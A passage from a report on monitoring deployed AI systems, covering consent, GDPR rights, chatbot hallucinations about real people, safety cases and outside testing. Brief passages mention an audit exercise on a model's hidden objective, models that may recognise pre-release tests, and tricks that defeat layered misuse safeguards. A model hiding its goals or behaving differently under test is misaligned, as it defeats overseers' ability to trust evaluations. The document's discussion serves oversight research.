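| Main result | With fewer positive posts in view, users wrote about one fewer positive word per thousand | AI comments changed minds three to six times as often as human ones, according to a draft |
| Reason for not asking | Users had accepted Facebook's data policy | Asking would have made the study unworkable |
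| Outcome | The journal published an expression of concern but did not retract the paper | The university warned the lead researcher, and the team did not publish |

Millar and Heppner cite the objection that accepting a data policy is not informed consent to emotional manipulation. The policy did not mention this experiment, and users had no chance to refuse it. The average effect was tiny, which is some defence, but a few people with depression could still have been seriously affected, and the study was not designed to find them.

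The Zurich team exposed fewer people but deceived them more. Its accounts posed as a rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. For some comments, the team used another AI model to guess the target's age, sex, ethnicity and politics from earlier posts. The forum's rules required people to disclose AI-written comments, and the university's ethics committee had advised the researchers to follow those rules and inform participants as far as possible. The forum's moderators learned of the study only after it was over. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment for harm before posting it and that society needed to know how persuasive such systems are.

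In both cases the researchers wanted to observe people who didn't know they were being studied, because people who know may behave differently. That is a scientific advantage, but the researchers could have gotten much of it in other ways. Facebook could have asked volunteers to let it alter their feeds for an unspecified week in the next six months. The moderators pointed out that OpenAI had studied persuasion using a downloaded copy of the same forum, without experimenting on its users. Such a study can compare the quality of arguments, though it can't show whether they would have changed the original posters' minds.

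### Volunteers and later users

Asking for consent also has a cost for the evidence, because people who agree to a pilot may differ from those who use the system later. Volunteers for the triage assistant may be younger, healthier and more comfortable typing. Suppose it gives dangerous advice to 1 in 1,000 patients who write fluently and 5 in 1,000 of those who don't. If 90% of the volunteers write fluently, the pilot's harm rate is

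0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 5 = 1.4 per 1,000.

If only 60% of all the clinic's patients do, the rate after full release will be

0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 5 = 2.6 per 1,000.

The harm rate nearly doubles although the assistant hasn't changed. A pilot of any size would have the same bias if it recruited the same mix of people.

The clinic can correct for this by measuring the two groups separately and weighting them by their shares of all patients. But among 10,000 volunteers, only 1,000 would write poorly, and about five of them would get dangerous advice. With five cases, the 95% confidence interval for that group's rate is about 1.6 to 11.7 per 1,000. Even if the clinic knew the fluent patients' rate perfectly, the overall rate could range from about 1.2 to 5.3 per 1,000. The clinic would do better to recruit more patients who write poorly, with interpreters to explain the form.

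Weighting also corrects only for differences that the clinic has recorded. Volunteers may trust computers more than other patients do and follow bad advice more readily, which would make the assistant look more dangerous than it is. Or the consent form, which describes the assistant's mistakes, may make them more cautious than later patients who never see one, so that the assistant would look safer than it is.

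Withdrawals can bias the result further. Under the EU AI Act, people who leave a test may ask for the immediate and permanent deletion of their personal data. If the clinic has found four dangerous errors and one of the affected patients has her record deleted, the measured harm rate could fall by a quarter. The clinic can avoid this by immediately adding each confirmed error to an anonymous count.

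Before the pilot, the clinic could run the assistant in shadow mode on every patient's written description and compare its errors for likely volunteers with those for everyone else, without exposing either group to them. The clinic would still need a lawful basis for using the patients' data, which, according to the European Commission's *Recital 141*, is separate from consent to the test.

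## Data-subject rights

Data-subject rights let people act after something has gone wrong with an AI system, whether or not they consented to its use beforehand. In the EU, most of these rights come from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which covers information about identifiable people, and the EU AI Act adds one more.

| Right | What a person can ask for | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
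| Access (GDPR Article 15) | A copy of her data and, for solely automated decisions, meaningful information about the logic | The copy must not harm other people's rights |
| Correction (Article 16) | A repair of inaccurate data | The organisation may dispute that the data are wrong |
| Erasure (Article 17) | Deletion, for instance of data no longer needed | The organisation may keep what it needs for legal duties or claims |
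| Objection (Article 21) | An end to processing based on the organisation's own interests or a public task | It may continue if it has compelling grounds |
| Automated decisions (Article 22) | Freedom from solely automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects | Exceptions for contracts, laws and explicit consent, usually with a right to human review |
| Explanation (AI Act Article 86) | The AI system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements | Covers only certain high-risk uses |

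### A refused loan

Suppose a woman in Munich applies online for an €8,000 loan. The bank asks a credit agency for her score, which is 88 out of 100, and the bank's software refuses every applicant below 95. No employee looks at the application. Her score is low because the agency's file on her contains an unpaid phone bill that belongs to another woman with the same name and date of birth.

An applicant who is refused credit first has to find out that the decision was automated. Under consumer credit rules that EU countries had to apply from 20 November 2026, a bank must tell her if it relied on automated processing, and she can ask for an explanation and a human review. But the bank can't explain a score it didn't calculate, so she also writes to the credit agency that calculated it.

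SCHUFA, Germany's largest credit agency, in effect told a refused loan applicant that the decision was the bank's. It disclosed the applicant's score and an outline of its method, but not which data it had used or how it had weighted them. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice held that calculating such a score is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if the lender "draws strongly" on it. The Court reasoned that there would otherwise be a gap in protection, because the lender lacks the information and the agency could deny having decided anything. The ruling clearly applies if a bank refuses everyone who scores below 95, but it is harder to apply if the bank also weighs income and savings.

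The agency has one month to answer, or three if the request is complex and it explains the delay within the first month. The Court's February 2025 ruling in Dun & Bradstreet Austria clarified what its answer must explain. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because of Dun & Bradstreet's automated credit assessment. An Austrian court found in 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had explained too little, and the dispute over what it had to tell the customer continued for more than five years.

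The Court of Justice held that the firm must explain, in a form the customer can understand, the procedure and principles it actually applied to the customer's data. Neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be enough. Saying how far different data would have changed the result could be enough. If a firm claims that the explanation would reveal a trade secret, it must show the disputed information to the authority or court, which then decides how much the customer may see.

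A good answer to the woman in Munich would be, "Your file contains an unpaid bill of €640. Without it, your score would have been 97." She could then see the error and that she lost the loan because of it.

She sends proof that the debt isn't hers and asks for a correction. While the agency checks, she can require it to stop using the disputed entry. Once it corrects the entry, it must tell everyone who received the wrong data, unless that is impossible or would take disproportionate effort. She also asks the bank for a human review, though the bank still doesn't have to lend to her. If either company refuses, she can complain to the data protection authority or go to court. Even without a dispute, the agency could take three months over the access request and three more over the correction, by which time she has probably found another way to pay for the car.

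The agency learns that its software confused two people if the clerk who fixes the file also tells the engineers. It doesn't learn how many other files have the same fault, or whether its scores are fair to people whose files are correct. The bank learns even less about its wrong refusals, because someone who is refused a loan never gets the chance to repay it. If another company built the scoring software, that company may not hear about any of these errors.

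### The law at the end of 2026

Article 86 of the AI Act will cover credit scoring, including decisions an employee makes with an AI system's help, so an employer or lender couldn't avoid it by having someone approve each recommendation. But Article 86 applies only to systems classed as high-risk, and the rules for classifying the listed uses now apply only from December 2027, so people probably can't rely on it before then. It also adds nothing where other EU law already gives the same right, so it may matter more to job applicants than to borrowers.

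The GDPR may change. The European Commission's *Digital Omnibus* (2025) proposed amendments, and the Council, which represents the member states, agreed its position in October 2026. Negotiations can't start until the European Parliament has a position too (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*). *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (Rudl, 2026) reports that this should happen in February. Until then, the existing rights stay as they are.

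The Commission wanted to let companies refuse access requests from people who "abuse" the right for purposes other than protecting their data. The Council of the EU's June draft, *Mandate for negotiations with the European Parliament* (2026), would instead require the company to show an abusive intention, for example by showing that the person offered to withdraw the request in return for a benefit. This is a better test, since an applicant who wants to know why she was refused a loan has no such intention. But the draft also treats a request as abusive if its aim is to "adversely affect a judicial procedure", and a company could try to stretch that to cover a worker gathering evidence for a lawsuit.

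The June draft also makes it easier to justify automated decisions. A company could call one necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. The draft keeps the right not to be subject to such decisions in its present form. The Commission had proposed to rewrite that right as a list of cases where automated decisions are allowed. Rudl reports that the Council's October position keeps the right to object to AI training based on a company's legitimate interests.

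The UK has already loosened its rules. Since February 2026, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has allowed organisations there to make serious decisions solely by automated means on most legal grounds, with stricter limits for sensitive data. They must still tell people about such decisions and let them comment, contest the result and obtain human intervention. An applicant refused by a bank may therefore be unable to object to the automation itself, but she can still challenge the result. When someone asks for their data, the organisation only has to make a reasonable and proportionate search.

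### Repairing one person's error

Data-subject rights can work well when a company keeps a wrong fact in a file and answers honestly, but many companies don't answer properly. For *How do App Vendors Respond to Subject Access Requests?*, Kröger, Lindemann and Herrmann (2020) sent requests to the makers of 225 mobile apps popular in Germany, in three rounds between 2015 and 2019. In each round, between 19% and 26% of the companies were unreachable or never replied, and some of the replies that did come were misleading. The share that fulfilled the request ranged from 15% to 53%, and fell between the start of GDPR enforcement and the end of the study.

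A credit agency handles far more requests than a small app maker and probably answers more of them. But explaining a score is harder than sending someone a copy of their account details, and the study did not test explanations.

False statements about a person can be harder to correct in a language model than in a database, because they may not be stored in any record. A credit agency can find an unpaid bill listed by mistake in its database and delete it. A chatbot generates its answer from billions of numbers, none of which stores a particular person's date of birth. It may give three users three different dates, and engineers can't look up where the wrong one came from and replace it.

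According to Fortune (2024), the Austrian privacy campaigner Max Schrems asked OpenAI to stop ChatGPT from giving a wrong date of birth for him, and the company told him this was impossible. *ChatGPT turns man into murderer* (heise online) reports that OpenAI said it could block certain prompts but could not correct the data. When Schrems asked for access to his data, the company reportedly sent only account information, according to datenschutz notizen. The campaign group noyb, which Schrems co-founded, complained to the Austrian authority in April 2024.

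A second complaint concerned a far more harmful error. When Arve Hjalmar Holmen, a Norwegian, asked ChatGPT who he was, it replied that he had been convicted of murdering two of his sons and sentenced to 21 years in prison, according to Fortune (2025). The crime and conviction were invented, but noyb's *AI hallucinations* says the answer mixed them with real details that identified him. In March 2025 noyb asked the Norwegian authority to make OpenAI delete the statement and adjust its model.

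It isn't settled which invented statements the GDPR covers. Meyerdierks and Jansen (2026) argue in *When AI hallucinates facts about individuals* that coverage depends on whether the output appears factual or fictional. By that test, an answer to "Who is Arve Hjalmar Holmen?" should be covered, but a murder story that a user asked the chatbot to invent might not be.

ChatGPT no longer gives the false answer about Holmen, and noyb attributes this to its ability to search the web. This may protect him from most people who look him up, but it doesn't show that the model would get the facts right without a search. The Decoder could not reproduce the false answer on ChatGPT or four other chatbots, and noted that without the full chat history nobody can tell whether earlier messages influenced it.

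When a chatbot has made a false claim, a few answers without it are weak evidence that the company has fixed the error. If the chatbot still repeats the claim in one answer out of 50, someone who asks 20 times has a 67% chance of never seeing it. By the rule of three, a tester would need about 150 answers, all without the claim, to be 95% confident that the rate is below one in 50. That result would apply only to the wording of the question tested.

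Blocking an answer is easier than correcting it, but less precise. In late 2024, users noticed that ChatGPT stopped mid-answer when it was about to write certain names, including that of Brian Hood, an Australian mayor who had threatened to sue after the chatbot falsely described him as a convicted criminal. Blocking a name also blocks true statements about that person and statements about others with the same name. The Council's June draft would allow a similar compromise for sensitive data, such as medical details, that a model has memorised. If removing the data is impossible or would take manifestly disproportionate effort, the company would have to stop the model from using them in its output.

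Neither complaint has led to a decision. The Austrian authority concluded that it could not handle the first complaint on its own, and Ireland's Data Protection Commission took it up in January 2025, according to noyb's *C078 OpenAI OpCo, LLC*. The Commission also took over the Holmen case, which noyb still listed as pending in late November 2026, twenty months after filing it.

Other regulators have had little more success with formal penalties. Italy fined OpenAI €15 million over ChatGPT's early handling of personal data, but a Rome court annulled the decision in March 2026. The Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe* (2026) describes the annulled decision as the only final GDPR enforcement decision in Europe about ChatGPT's launch period. Informal pressure achieved more. After Italy temporarily banned ChatGPT in 2023, OpenAI added a privacy notice, an age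 check and a way for users to keep their data out of training within weeks. These changes helped many people but did not give anyone a way to correct a false statement.

### Finding systematic errors from pooled requests

A person who finds someone else's debt on her file will probably assume a clerk made a mistake. If 200 refused applicants compare their files and 30 find debts belonging to people who share their names, they have good evidence that the agency's matching software is at fault. They do not need the agency's permission to make this comparison or rely on the agency to choose the cases. This is the best argument for pooling files, and it is particularly strong where a company does not want to look for the fault itself.

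*Collectively exercising the right of access* (Mahieu, Asghari and van Eeten, 2018) describes a study in which participants sent more than a hundred access requests and shared the replies. The study found widespread failures to comply with the law, and participants felt they learned little from the replies about how organisations used their personal data. Comparing replies was more useful, because participants could see when one organisation had withheld what another had disclosed.

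In 2018 the German campaign OpenSCHUFA asked people to request their credit files and donate them. Journalists analysed a few thousand files and found that some people had rather poor scores despite having no negative entries, and that versions of the score for the same person differed noticeably. Both patterns would have been hard to recognise in a single file. But the donors weren't typical of the population, so the journalists couldn't tell from the files how common these problems were.

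Drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola have shown that a smaller group can enforce its right of access with the help of a union and lawyers. *Workplace Data Abuses Could Soon Be Harder to Uncover* (Turki, 2026) describes how six Uber drivers asked for their data and for information about how the company's systems matched them with passengers, set prices and used ratings. Ola drivers brought a similar case. In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ordered both companies to disclose specified data and explain certain automated decisions. The Dutch courts also rejected the argument that drivers abused the right of access by using it to strengthen their collective position.

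In a related case, four Uber drivers challenged the deactivation of their accounts after software flagged them for suspected fraud. For three of them, the court found that Uber had not shown meaningful human involvement in the decisions. The company had not heard the drivers' side, and it had not shown that its reviewers had enough information and authority to overturn the software's result. This fault in the process could affect any driver the software flags. The cases didn't establish what share of flagged drivers were innocent.

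The court cases were also slow compared with software development, since a company can release many new versions of its software in three years. The first drivers went to court in 2020, and in October 2023 a Dutch court ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties for failing to comply with the deactivation ruling.

A study for the European Trade Union Institute applied the Commission's proposed GDPR changes to four past workplace cases. According to Turki, it concluded that workers would find it harder to get similar results, because employers could object to requests made to gather evidence and could more easily defend automated decisions as necessary. The Council's June draft reduces the first concern by requiring proof of abusive intent, but the second still applies.

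Even without such obstacles, a pool of requests can reveal a fault but is a poor way to measure how often it occurs. Suppose an agency's matching fault affects 2,000 of 100,000 refused applicants. One in ten of those affected requests their file, because they know they have no debts, but only one in a hundred of the others does. If 30% of both groups share the replies, the pool will have 60 files with the fault and 294 without it. The fault then appears in 17% of the pooled files, more than eight times its true rate of 2%.

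Most people never ask, often because they don't know software was involved. AI may make it easier to ask. Brennan (2026), in *Surge in complaints to Data Protection Commission as people use AI*, reports that people in Ireland are using it to write their complaints, and that the regulator has asked them to keep submissions short. More complaints could reveal more faults, but they could also slow the regulator, which has yet to decide either of the OpenAI cases.

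Refused applicants also can't test for discrimination by comparing only their own files. They need the files of similar people who got loans and have no reason to complain, and they need to know everyone's ethnicity, which the bank probably doesn't record. The bank can run this test more easily. The July 2026 amendment by the European Parliament and Council lets more companies, including those that use AI systems built by others, process sensitive data to detect and correct bias, under strict conditions. But the bank may not publish an embarrassing result.

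Some harms from AI systems don't appear in the data that the harmed person has a right to see. If a driverless taxi delays an ambulance, the patient can't learn this from her own data. If a triage assistant sends thousands of healthy people to hospital, someone who waits longer as a result may never have used the assistant. If a chatbot wrongly tells a woman that her husband is having an affair, her right to privacy could prevent the company from showing him the conversation.

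### Deletion and the records that monitoring needs

The woman in Munich may want the agency to erase every trace of the false debt once it has corrected her file. Its engineers may want to keep the faulty entry and the other woman's details to check that the next version of the software doesn't confuse the two women again. Both wishes are reasonable. The GDPR allows an organisation to keep data it needs for a legal duty or claim, but possible usefulness for testing is a much weaker reason to keep identifiable data.

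Deletion can distort a bank's tests, just as withdrawals can distort a pilot's harm rate. If the bank tests every new version on 500 stored applications and the current version gets 50 of them wrong, erasing 20 of those 50 lowers its measured error rate from 10% to 6.25%. The bank can still compare versions fairly by running the old and new ones on the same remaining cases. It can't recover the 20 difficult cases it has lost, although engineers may be able to write artificial ones that expose the same fault.

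Erasing records too early can harm the people it is meant to protect. If a bank deletes its decision logs after a month, an applicant who asks in the second month can't find out why it refused her. The AI Act's postponed rules will require organisations that use high-risk systems to keep the logs they control for at least six months, unless other law, especially data protection law, sets a different period. Six months of logs are enough to investigate a prompt complaint, but not to detect a pattern that takes years to emerge.

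Keeping all data is also a poor solution. From May to September 2025, a US court order made OpenAI keep ChatGPT conversations that users had deleted, because *The New York Times* wanted evidence for its copyright lawsuit against the company. The order affected people who had no part in the dispute, such as someone who had deleted a conversation about an illness.

A bank can reduce the conflict by deciding at the start how long it needs each kind of record. It could keep anonymous counts of decisions and confirmed errors for each software version indefinitely, and full applications only for as long as applicants can challenge a decision. For cases it wants to reuse in tests, it could replace names with codes, restrict access and set a date for deletion. Privacy-preserving summaries of logs can show which kinds of complaint are becoming more common, but the bank can't use them to explain to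 the woman in Munich why it refused her loan.

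## When the evidence can support a safety claim

A record of use can show that a system is safe only if someone argues that it covers the right people, software and harms. A safety case sets out that argument. *AssuranceOps*, from DNV, a company that sells assurance services, gives the example of a claim that an autonomous ship can navigate safely in fog. That claim depends on two smaller ones, that the ship's vision software copes with poor visibility and that its navigation system still works well in those conditions.

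### A safety case for the triage assistant

The clinic claims that, of the adults who need emergency care, the assistant advises fewer than one in 5,000 to stay at home. The claim applies to one version of the software, used in the daytime by adults who write in English. A nurse reviews all advice to stay at home before the patient sees it.

Suppose the company has tested this version on 15,000 past urgent cases from twenty clinics, described in the patients' own words, and it made no errors. By the rule of three, that supports the claim for patients like those. The clinic then ran the assistant in shadow mode for three months and found no errors among about 450 urgent patients. The shadow-mode results alone would only support an error rate of at most one in 150.

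The clinic would need eight years to establish the rate from its own patients. Meanwhile, it can use field evidence to check the assumptions that connect the past cases to its present patients, and it may find out within weeks if one is wrong.

| What the argument relies on | What the clinic measures | Threshold | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| The error rate is below one in 5,000 | Urgent patients whom the assistant advised to stay at home, found by nurses or follow-up calls | One case | Nurses alone handle that symptom until engineers find the cause |
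| | | Two cases in a year | The clinic withdraws the claim and switches the assistant off |
| Patients resemble those in the past cases | Share who write in fragments | 10%, twice the share in the past cases | These patients go straight to a nurse, and the assistant returns to shadow mode for them |
| The software hasn't changed | Answers to 500 stored cases every night | Any urgent case marked as safe at home | The company restores the earlier version |
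| Nurses still question the advice | Planted errors that nurses catch | Fewer than 18 in 20 | Nurses record their own view before they see the advice |
| The clinic learns what happens to patients | Share of patients sent home who answer a follow-up call | Below 90% | Weeks without a known error stop counting towards the claim |

The clinic has two thresholds for errors because a single error doesn't refute the claim. With 1,825 urgent patients a year and a true error rate of exactly one in 5,000, the chance of at least one error in a year is 31%. The chance of two or more is only 5%, so a second error in the same year is a good reason to withdraw the claim.

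### Safety performance indicators under UL 4600

UL 4600, a safety standard for autonomous products such as driverless cars, requires developers to use measurements like these, which it calls safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, define an indicator as a measured quantity with a threshold, tied to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim is false and the developer has to repair the argument or the car. How smoothly a car takes corners is a safety indicator only if a safety claim depends on it. The share of pedestrians that one camera misses becomes an indicator only after someone works out how many it can miss before the car's other sensors no longer make up for it.

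Some thresholds make sense only for a whole fleet. If the safety case allows one incident of some kind per 100 million kilometres, a single incident may be within the limit. The company has to check the whole fleet's record to see whether there have been too many incidents.

Lagging indicators count harm that has already happened, such as crashes. Leading indicators, such as unexpected activations of a backup system, can warn of harm before it happens. Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues write in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators* (2024) that lagging indicators alone are not enough under UL 4600. In the clinic's table, only the count of confirmed errors is clearly lagging. When an indicator crosses its threshold, a car company can reduce its cars' speeds, keep them out of certain areas or, in an extreme case, ground the fleet.

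A claim can be false while every indicator looks normal, so Ratiu and colleagues propose further indicators to check the monitoring itself. One would register a crash that no leading indicator had predicted. Another would register new violations that arrive before staff have finished analysing the previous ones, which means the team can't keep up. A third would register violations that continue after the company has supposedly fixed the cause. The proposal is sensible, but they had not yet tested it. Under this proposal, if a patient died at home while every measurement was within its threshold, the clinic would have to revise the table as well as investigate the death.

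Koopman and Widen point out that under the UL 4600 standard, whoever writes the safety case defines what "safe" means. A company could meet every threshold by choosing easy ones, so an outside reader has to judge the thresholds as well as the results.

### Safety cases that change with the system

Anthropic and Google DeepMind both include safety cases in their plans for managing the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. In *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) object that a safety case for such a model is usually an argument, made at release, that tests have found nothing dangerous. An aircraft engine is safe because engineers made careful decisions throughout its design, and testing it by firing birds into it is only one of many checks. Feakins and colleagues want developers to start AI safety cases before training, when they can still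 change how a model learns about weapons, and to continue them until they retire the model.

Older industries have had trouble keeping safety cases in use after approval. Safety engineers call a case that nobody opens again "shelf-ware". DNV proposes updating the case with every release, reported problem or new evidence, and rechecking only the affected parts. AI research has so far paid little attention to this. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) reviewed 112 studies and found that at most 10% linked safety claims both to monitoring in use and to decisions about what to do with the results.

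Updating a safety case automatically is risky because software can refresh the numbers without anyone checking the reasoning. Suppose a company claims that its chatbot can't send private information to strangers, and supports this with nightly tests of its answers. If the company then connects the chatbot to users' email, the test scores may stay the same, but they no longer support the claim because the tests don't cover the emails the chatbot can send.

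### Seven conditions for relying on use

Monitored use can support a claim like the clinic's under seven conditions, each of which prevents a different failure.

The clinic needs enough evidence to justify the risk before it exposes its first patients to the assistant. Otherwise, it would be using those patients to find out whether the assistant is safe. If the clinic had only its shadow-mode results, the next 1,000 urgent patients could include six or seven whom the assistant would wrongly advise to stay at home. Prior evidence also limits how far the clinic can expand, because a clean record supports only a certain amount of further use, called the confidence horizon.

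A lack of reported harm is evidence of safety only if people would be able to see the harm and trace it to the system. Pan and colleagues give the example of a maintenance assistant that finds an outdated procedure and presents it as current to a technician, who follows it. No single part of the system seems to have failed, so an investigator might blame the technician and record no fault in the AI.

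Monitoring has to measure how much a system is used as well as count incidents, because the number of incidents can fall while the rate rises. If monthly complaints about a chatbot drop from ten to five while monthly conversations drop from 10,000 to 2,500, the complaint rate has doubled.

The clinic must also measure what share of errors its monitoring detects. Otherwise, when the monitoring finds no errors, the clinic can't tell whether the assistant is safe or the monitoring is missing every error.

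Whoever is in charge must be able to act faster than the harm spreads. Otherwise even an accurate warning comes too late, because the harm grows with every day of delay. The clinic can meet this condition if the head doctor can switch the assistant off in a minute, but not if she has to wait for the company's next software release.

The harms that the clinic learns from must be ones that people can reverse or compensate. Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, and a Canadian tribunal ordered the airline to pay him. Money was an adequate remedy there, but it can't make up for a patient's death at home. The clinic has to rely on prior evidence and the nurse's review to make harms like that very unlikely from the start.

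Finally, the system has to stay the same, or somebody has to reassess it when it changes. Otherwise, people could rely on a good record from a version that no longer exists. This condition is hardest to meet for systems that change themselves as they gain experience. Pan and colleagues recommend treating each lasting change as a new version that needs fresh approval and monitoring.

Strength in one condition doesn't make up for weakness in another. Even with a detector that catches 99% of errors, evaluators can't calculate a harm rate if they don't know the exposure. An accurate estimate of the harm rate also doesn't help patients the assistant has already harmed.

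### Planting faults to test the monitor

The clinic can measure the sensitivity of its monitoring by planting errors and checking whether the nurse catches them. A doctor from outside the triage team writes an invented patient's description of a heart attack, attaches the advice to rest at home, and slips it into the nurse's queue. Because the patient is invented, a missed error harms nobody, and the clinic leaves the case out of its error counts.

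The doctor can test different things by planting the error in different places. A false entry in the queue tests only the nurse. If an actor poses as a patient and later complains to reception about bad advice, the clinic can also find out whether the complaint reaches the head doctor and how long that takes.

Suppose the nurses catch 18 of 20 planted errors. The best estimate of their sensitivity is 90%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 68% to 99%, so they could be missing anywhere from one error in 80 to nearly one in three. If the monitoring caught everything, the claim of one error in 5,000 would need 15,000 urgent patients with no error found. At a sensitivity of 90% it needs about 16,700, and at 68% about 22,000. With five urgent patients a day, that would take about nine years at 90% and twelve at 68%.

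A pass mark of 18 out of 20 planted errors is also unreliable. Nurses who really catch 90% of errors will fail about a third of the time, and nurses who catch only 75% will pass about one time in eleven. If the clinic planted 200 errors and the nurses caught 180, the interval would narrow to about 85% to 94%. The clinic could reach that number in a year by planting four errors a week.

Planting more errors wouldn't help if they were easier to spot than real ones. A doctor who invents a heart attack will probably describe a typical one, and the assistant's real mistakes are more likely to involve unusual ones. The clinic can partly correct for this by copying errors from other clinics' incident reports. It should also plant errors rarely, because nurses who expect one in every ten cases will look harder than usual. Even a careful test measures sensitivity only to the kinds of error the clinic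 plants.

### Who holds the data and who can stop the system

Others must be able to check assurance claims, and people who check their own work have a conflict of interest. Outsiders have less reason to be lenient, but they may lack the access they need. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, favour outside reviewers who examine how an organisation built and runs a system as well as the results it produces. They tried their method on a company's tool for labelling documents and a public agency's tool for allocating housing help, and interviewed six experts about the method. They found early evidence that it is usable and can identify problems, but didn't test whether it makes systems safer over time.

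Access to data can decide whether a review succeeds. Rao and colleagues describe an exercise in which teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective. The teams that succeeded relied heavily on samples of the training data, and the team without access to that data failed. For the triage assistant, the company may have the conversations, the clinic may have the nurses' decisions, and a hospital may have the records of what happened next. A reviewer who sees only one of these can't check the claim.

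The reviewer also needs the right to publish without the company's permission. Suppose an unsafe system has a 20% chance of passing any one review. If the company commissions five independent reviews, it has a 67% chance of getting at least one pass, and it could publish only the passes. Registering each review publicly before it starts would make it harder to hide the failures.

Somebody other than the seller should also be able to order a stop. At the clinic this could be the head doctor, as long as her pay doesn't depend on how many patients the assistant handles. A regulator is under less of this pressure but usually learns of problems later. It is probably best to let either of them stop the system and require both to agree before it restarts.

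### Testing seven chatbots before an election

Outsiders can do useful monitoring even without a company's records. *We Need Ongoing Monitoring of AI and Political Information* (Metaxa and Engler, 2026) argues that policymakers and the public need such monitoring to understand how AI affects politics and to have a say in it. The US midterm elections of November 2026 prompted several attempts at this kind of monitoring.

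The largest such study was for the non-profit Innovating for the Public Good. *New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) reports results from 151,872 answers by seven AI services. The researchers took their questions from Google's most common autocomplete suggestions and covered 63 close races. In an October sample, 13.9% of answers about how to vote were outdated or misstated a fact, and 5.9% could have led a voter to miss a deadline, go on the wrong day or skip a required step.

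According to Gardner, about a third of Claude's answers about voting were wrong or out of date, as were a quarter of Copilot's and a tenth of ChatGPT's. In Arizona, Nevada and Texas, 32% of voting questions in Spanish got a refusal, an error message or no answer, compared with 14% of the same questions in English.

In April, Anthropic's *An update on our election safeguards* (2026) had said that AI models could be good for democracy if they answered such questions accurately and impartially. After the test, Anthropic said some of Claude's safeguards may have been inactive because part of the test used its interface for developers. This objection is fair in principle, since a safety claim about a consumer app applies to the app, not the developer interface. But the non-profit says it got comparable results on Claude's website, so the missing safeguards probably don't explain most of the errors.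 Microsoft said it had improved Copilot's election answers, which anyone could check by asking Copilot the same questions again.

The test satisfies some of the seven conditions much better than others. Researchers can identify wrong answers before any voter is harmed, because election offices publish the correct ones. But they don't know how many real voters asked each service such questions. If four-fifths of voters used a service that is wrong 10% of the time and the rest used one that is wrong a third of the time, about 15% of answers would be wrong. If the shares were reversed, about 29% would be. The companies could supply these usage figures from their logs.

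The timing was also poor for limiting harm. Gardner published the results on 26 October, eight days before the election and after the registration deadline had passed in many states. Correcting the answers later cannot restore a missed vote. The questions were predictable, so the companies could have run the same test in the summer.

ISD's *Chatbots and the Ballot Box* (2026) describes another outside test of six models, published in September. The test also covered the sources the models cited and how they handled false claims that users introduced. Repeated tests by different groups are valuable because a company can't easily dismiss all of them as the product of one unusual method.

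### Cost, competition and visibility

Outsiders can run such tests, so companies could presumably do more monitoring themselves. Rao and colleagues recorded three obstacles to this that experts raised repeatedly at the NIST workshops.

Some participants said that organisations may avoid monitoring because it is expensive, especially when it needs human reviewers or covers AI agents working on long tasks. If a triage nurse spends three minutes checking each of fifty recommendations a day, the clinic pays for two and a half hours of her time daily. Qualified people are also hard to hire. Research that Rao and colleagues cite suggests that developers may have to accept slightly weaker models or higher running costs to keep agents easy to monitor.

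Competition makes it harder to justify these costs. Participants said that customers may not pay extra for monitoring and that developers are under pressure to move quickly. Reporting incidents also embarrasses the company that does it, although everyone else benefits. Rules meant to protect people also cause some delay. One participant complained that an organisation can take months to approve even a study exempt from full ethical review. Requiring every competitor to do the same monitoring would reduce the disadvantage, although the cost would still be harder for small companies to bear.

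The third obstacle is limited visibility. A developer often doesn't know how its customers use a model, and the customers can't see how the model works. Privacy law and contracts may prevent either from sharing records. An employer may not know which AI systems its staff use, because some use personal accounts. Participants also said that organisations lack agreed baselines and thresholds, which a clinic would need to fill in a table like the one above.

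The workshops show what practitioners find difficult, but not how much monitoring each obstacle prevents. Limited visibility seems the hardest to overcome with money alone, because even a clinic with an unlimited budget couldn't inspect records that a hospital is forbidden to share.

### Harm that nobody can undo

The conditions are hardest to meet when a single failure could be catastrophic, such as an AI model helping someone make a biological weapon. Some people think an independent body should have to approve such a model before release. Others think the risks that matter become apparent only when the model is in use, and that several layers of safeguards are enough protection in the meantime.

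The best argument for requiring approval before deployment is that monitoring relies on events for evidence, and the first event may be the catastrophe. A clean record offers little reassurance because, by the rule of three, three years without a catastrophe show with 95% confidence only that catastrophes happen less than once a year on average.

Opponents can answer that an approving body needs evidence too, and that tests before release are a poor source of it. Models may recognise the tests, and nobody can foresee every use. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) finds that the field lacks a stable scientific consensus, so the body would have no settled standard to apply. The body might approve a dangerous model, creating false confidence, or block one that would have helped people defend against attacks.

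Proponents of monitored deployment can also argue that several safeguards together stop far more attempts at misuse than any one alone. Suppose the model refuses most dangerous requests, a separate classifier checks its answers, and staff watch for suspicious accounts. If each layer misses one attempt in ten and they fail independently, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through all three. Deployment also gives the company warning before a catastrophe, because it can see how many attempts got past two layers before the third stopped them.

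Supporters of prior approval can reply that layers often fail together. If 2% of attempts use a trick that defeats all three layers, at least 20 in 1,000 will succeed instead of one. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents built on the same model tended to fail on the same tasks, so it is wrong to multiply their failure rates. A company can also pay skilled outsiders to attack its layers before release, so layered safeguards can count in favor of approving a model without removing the need for approval.

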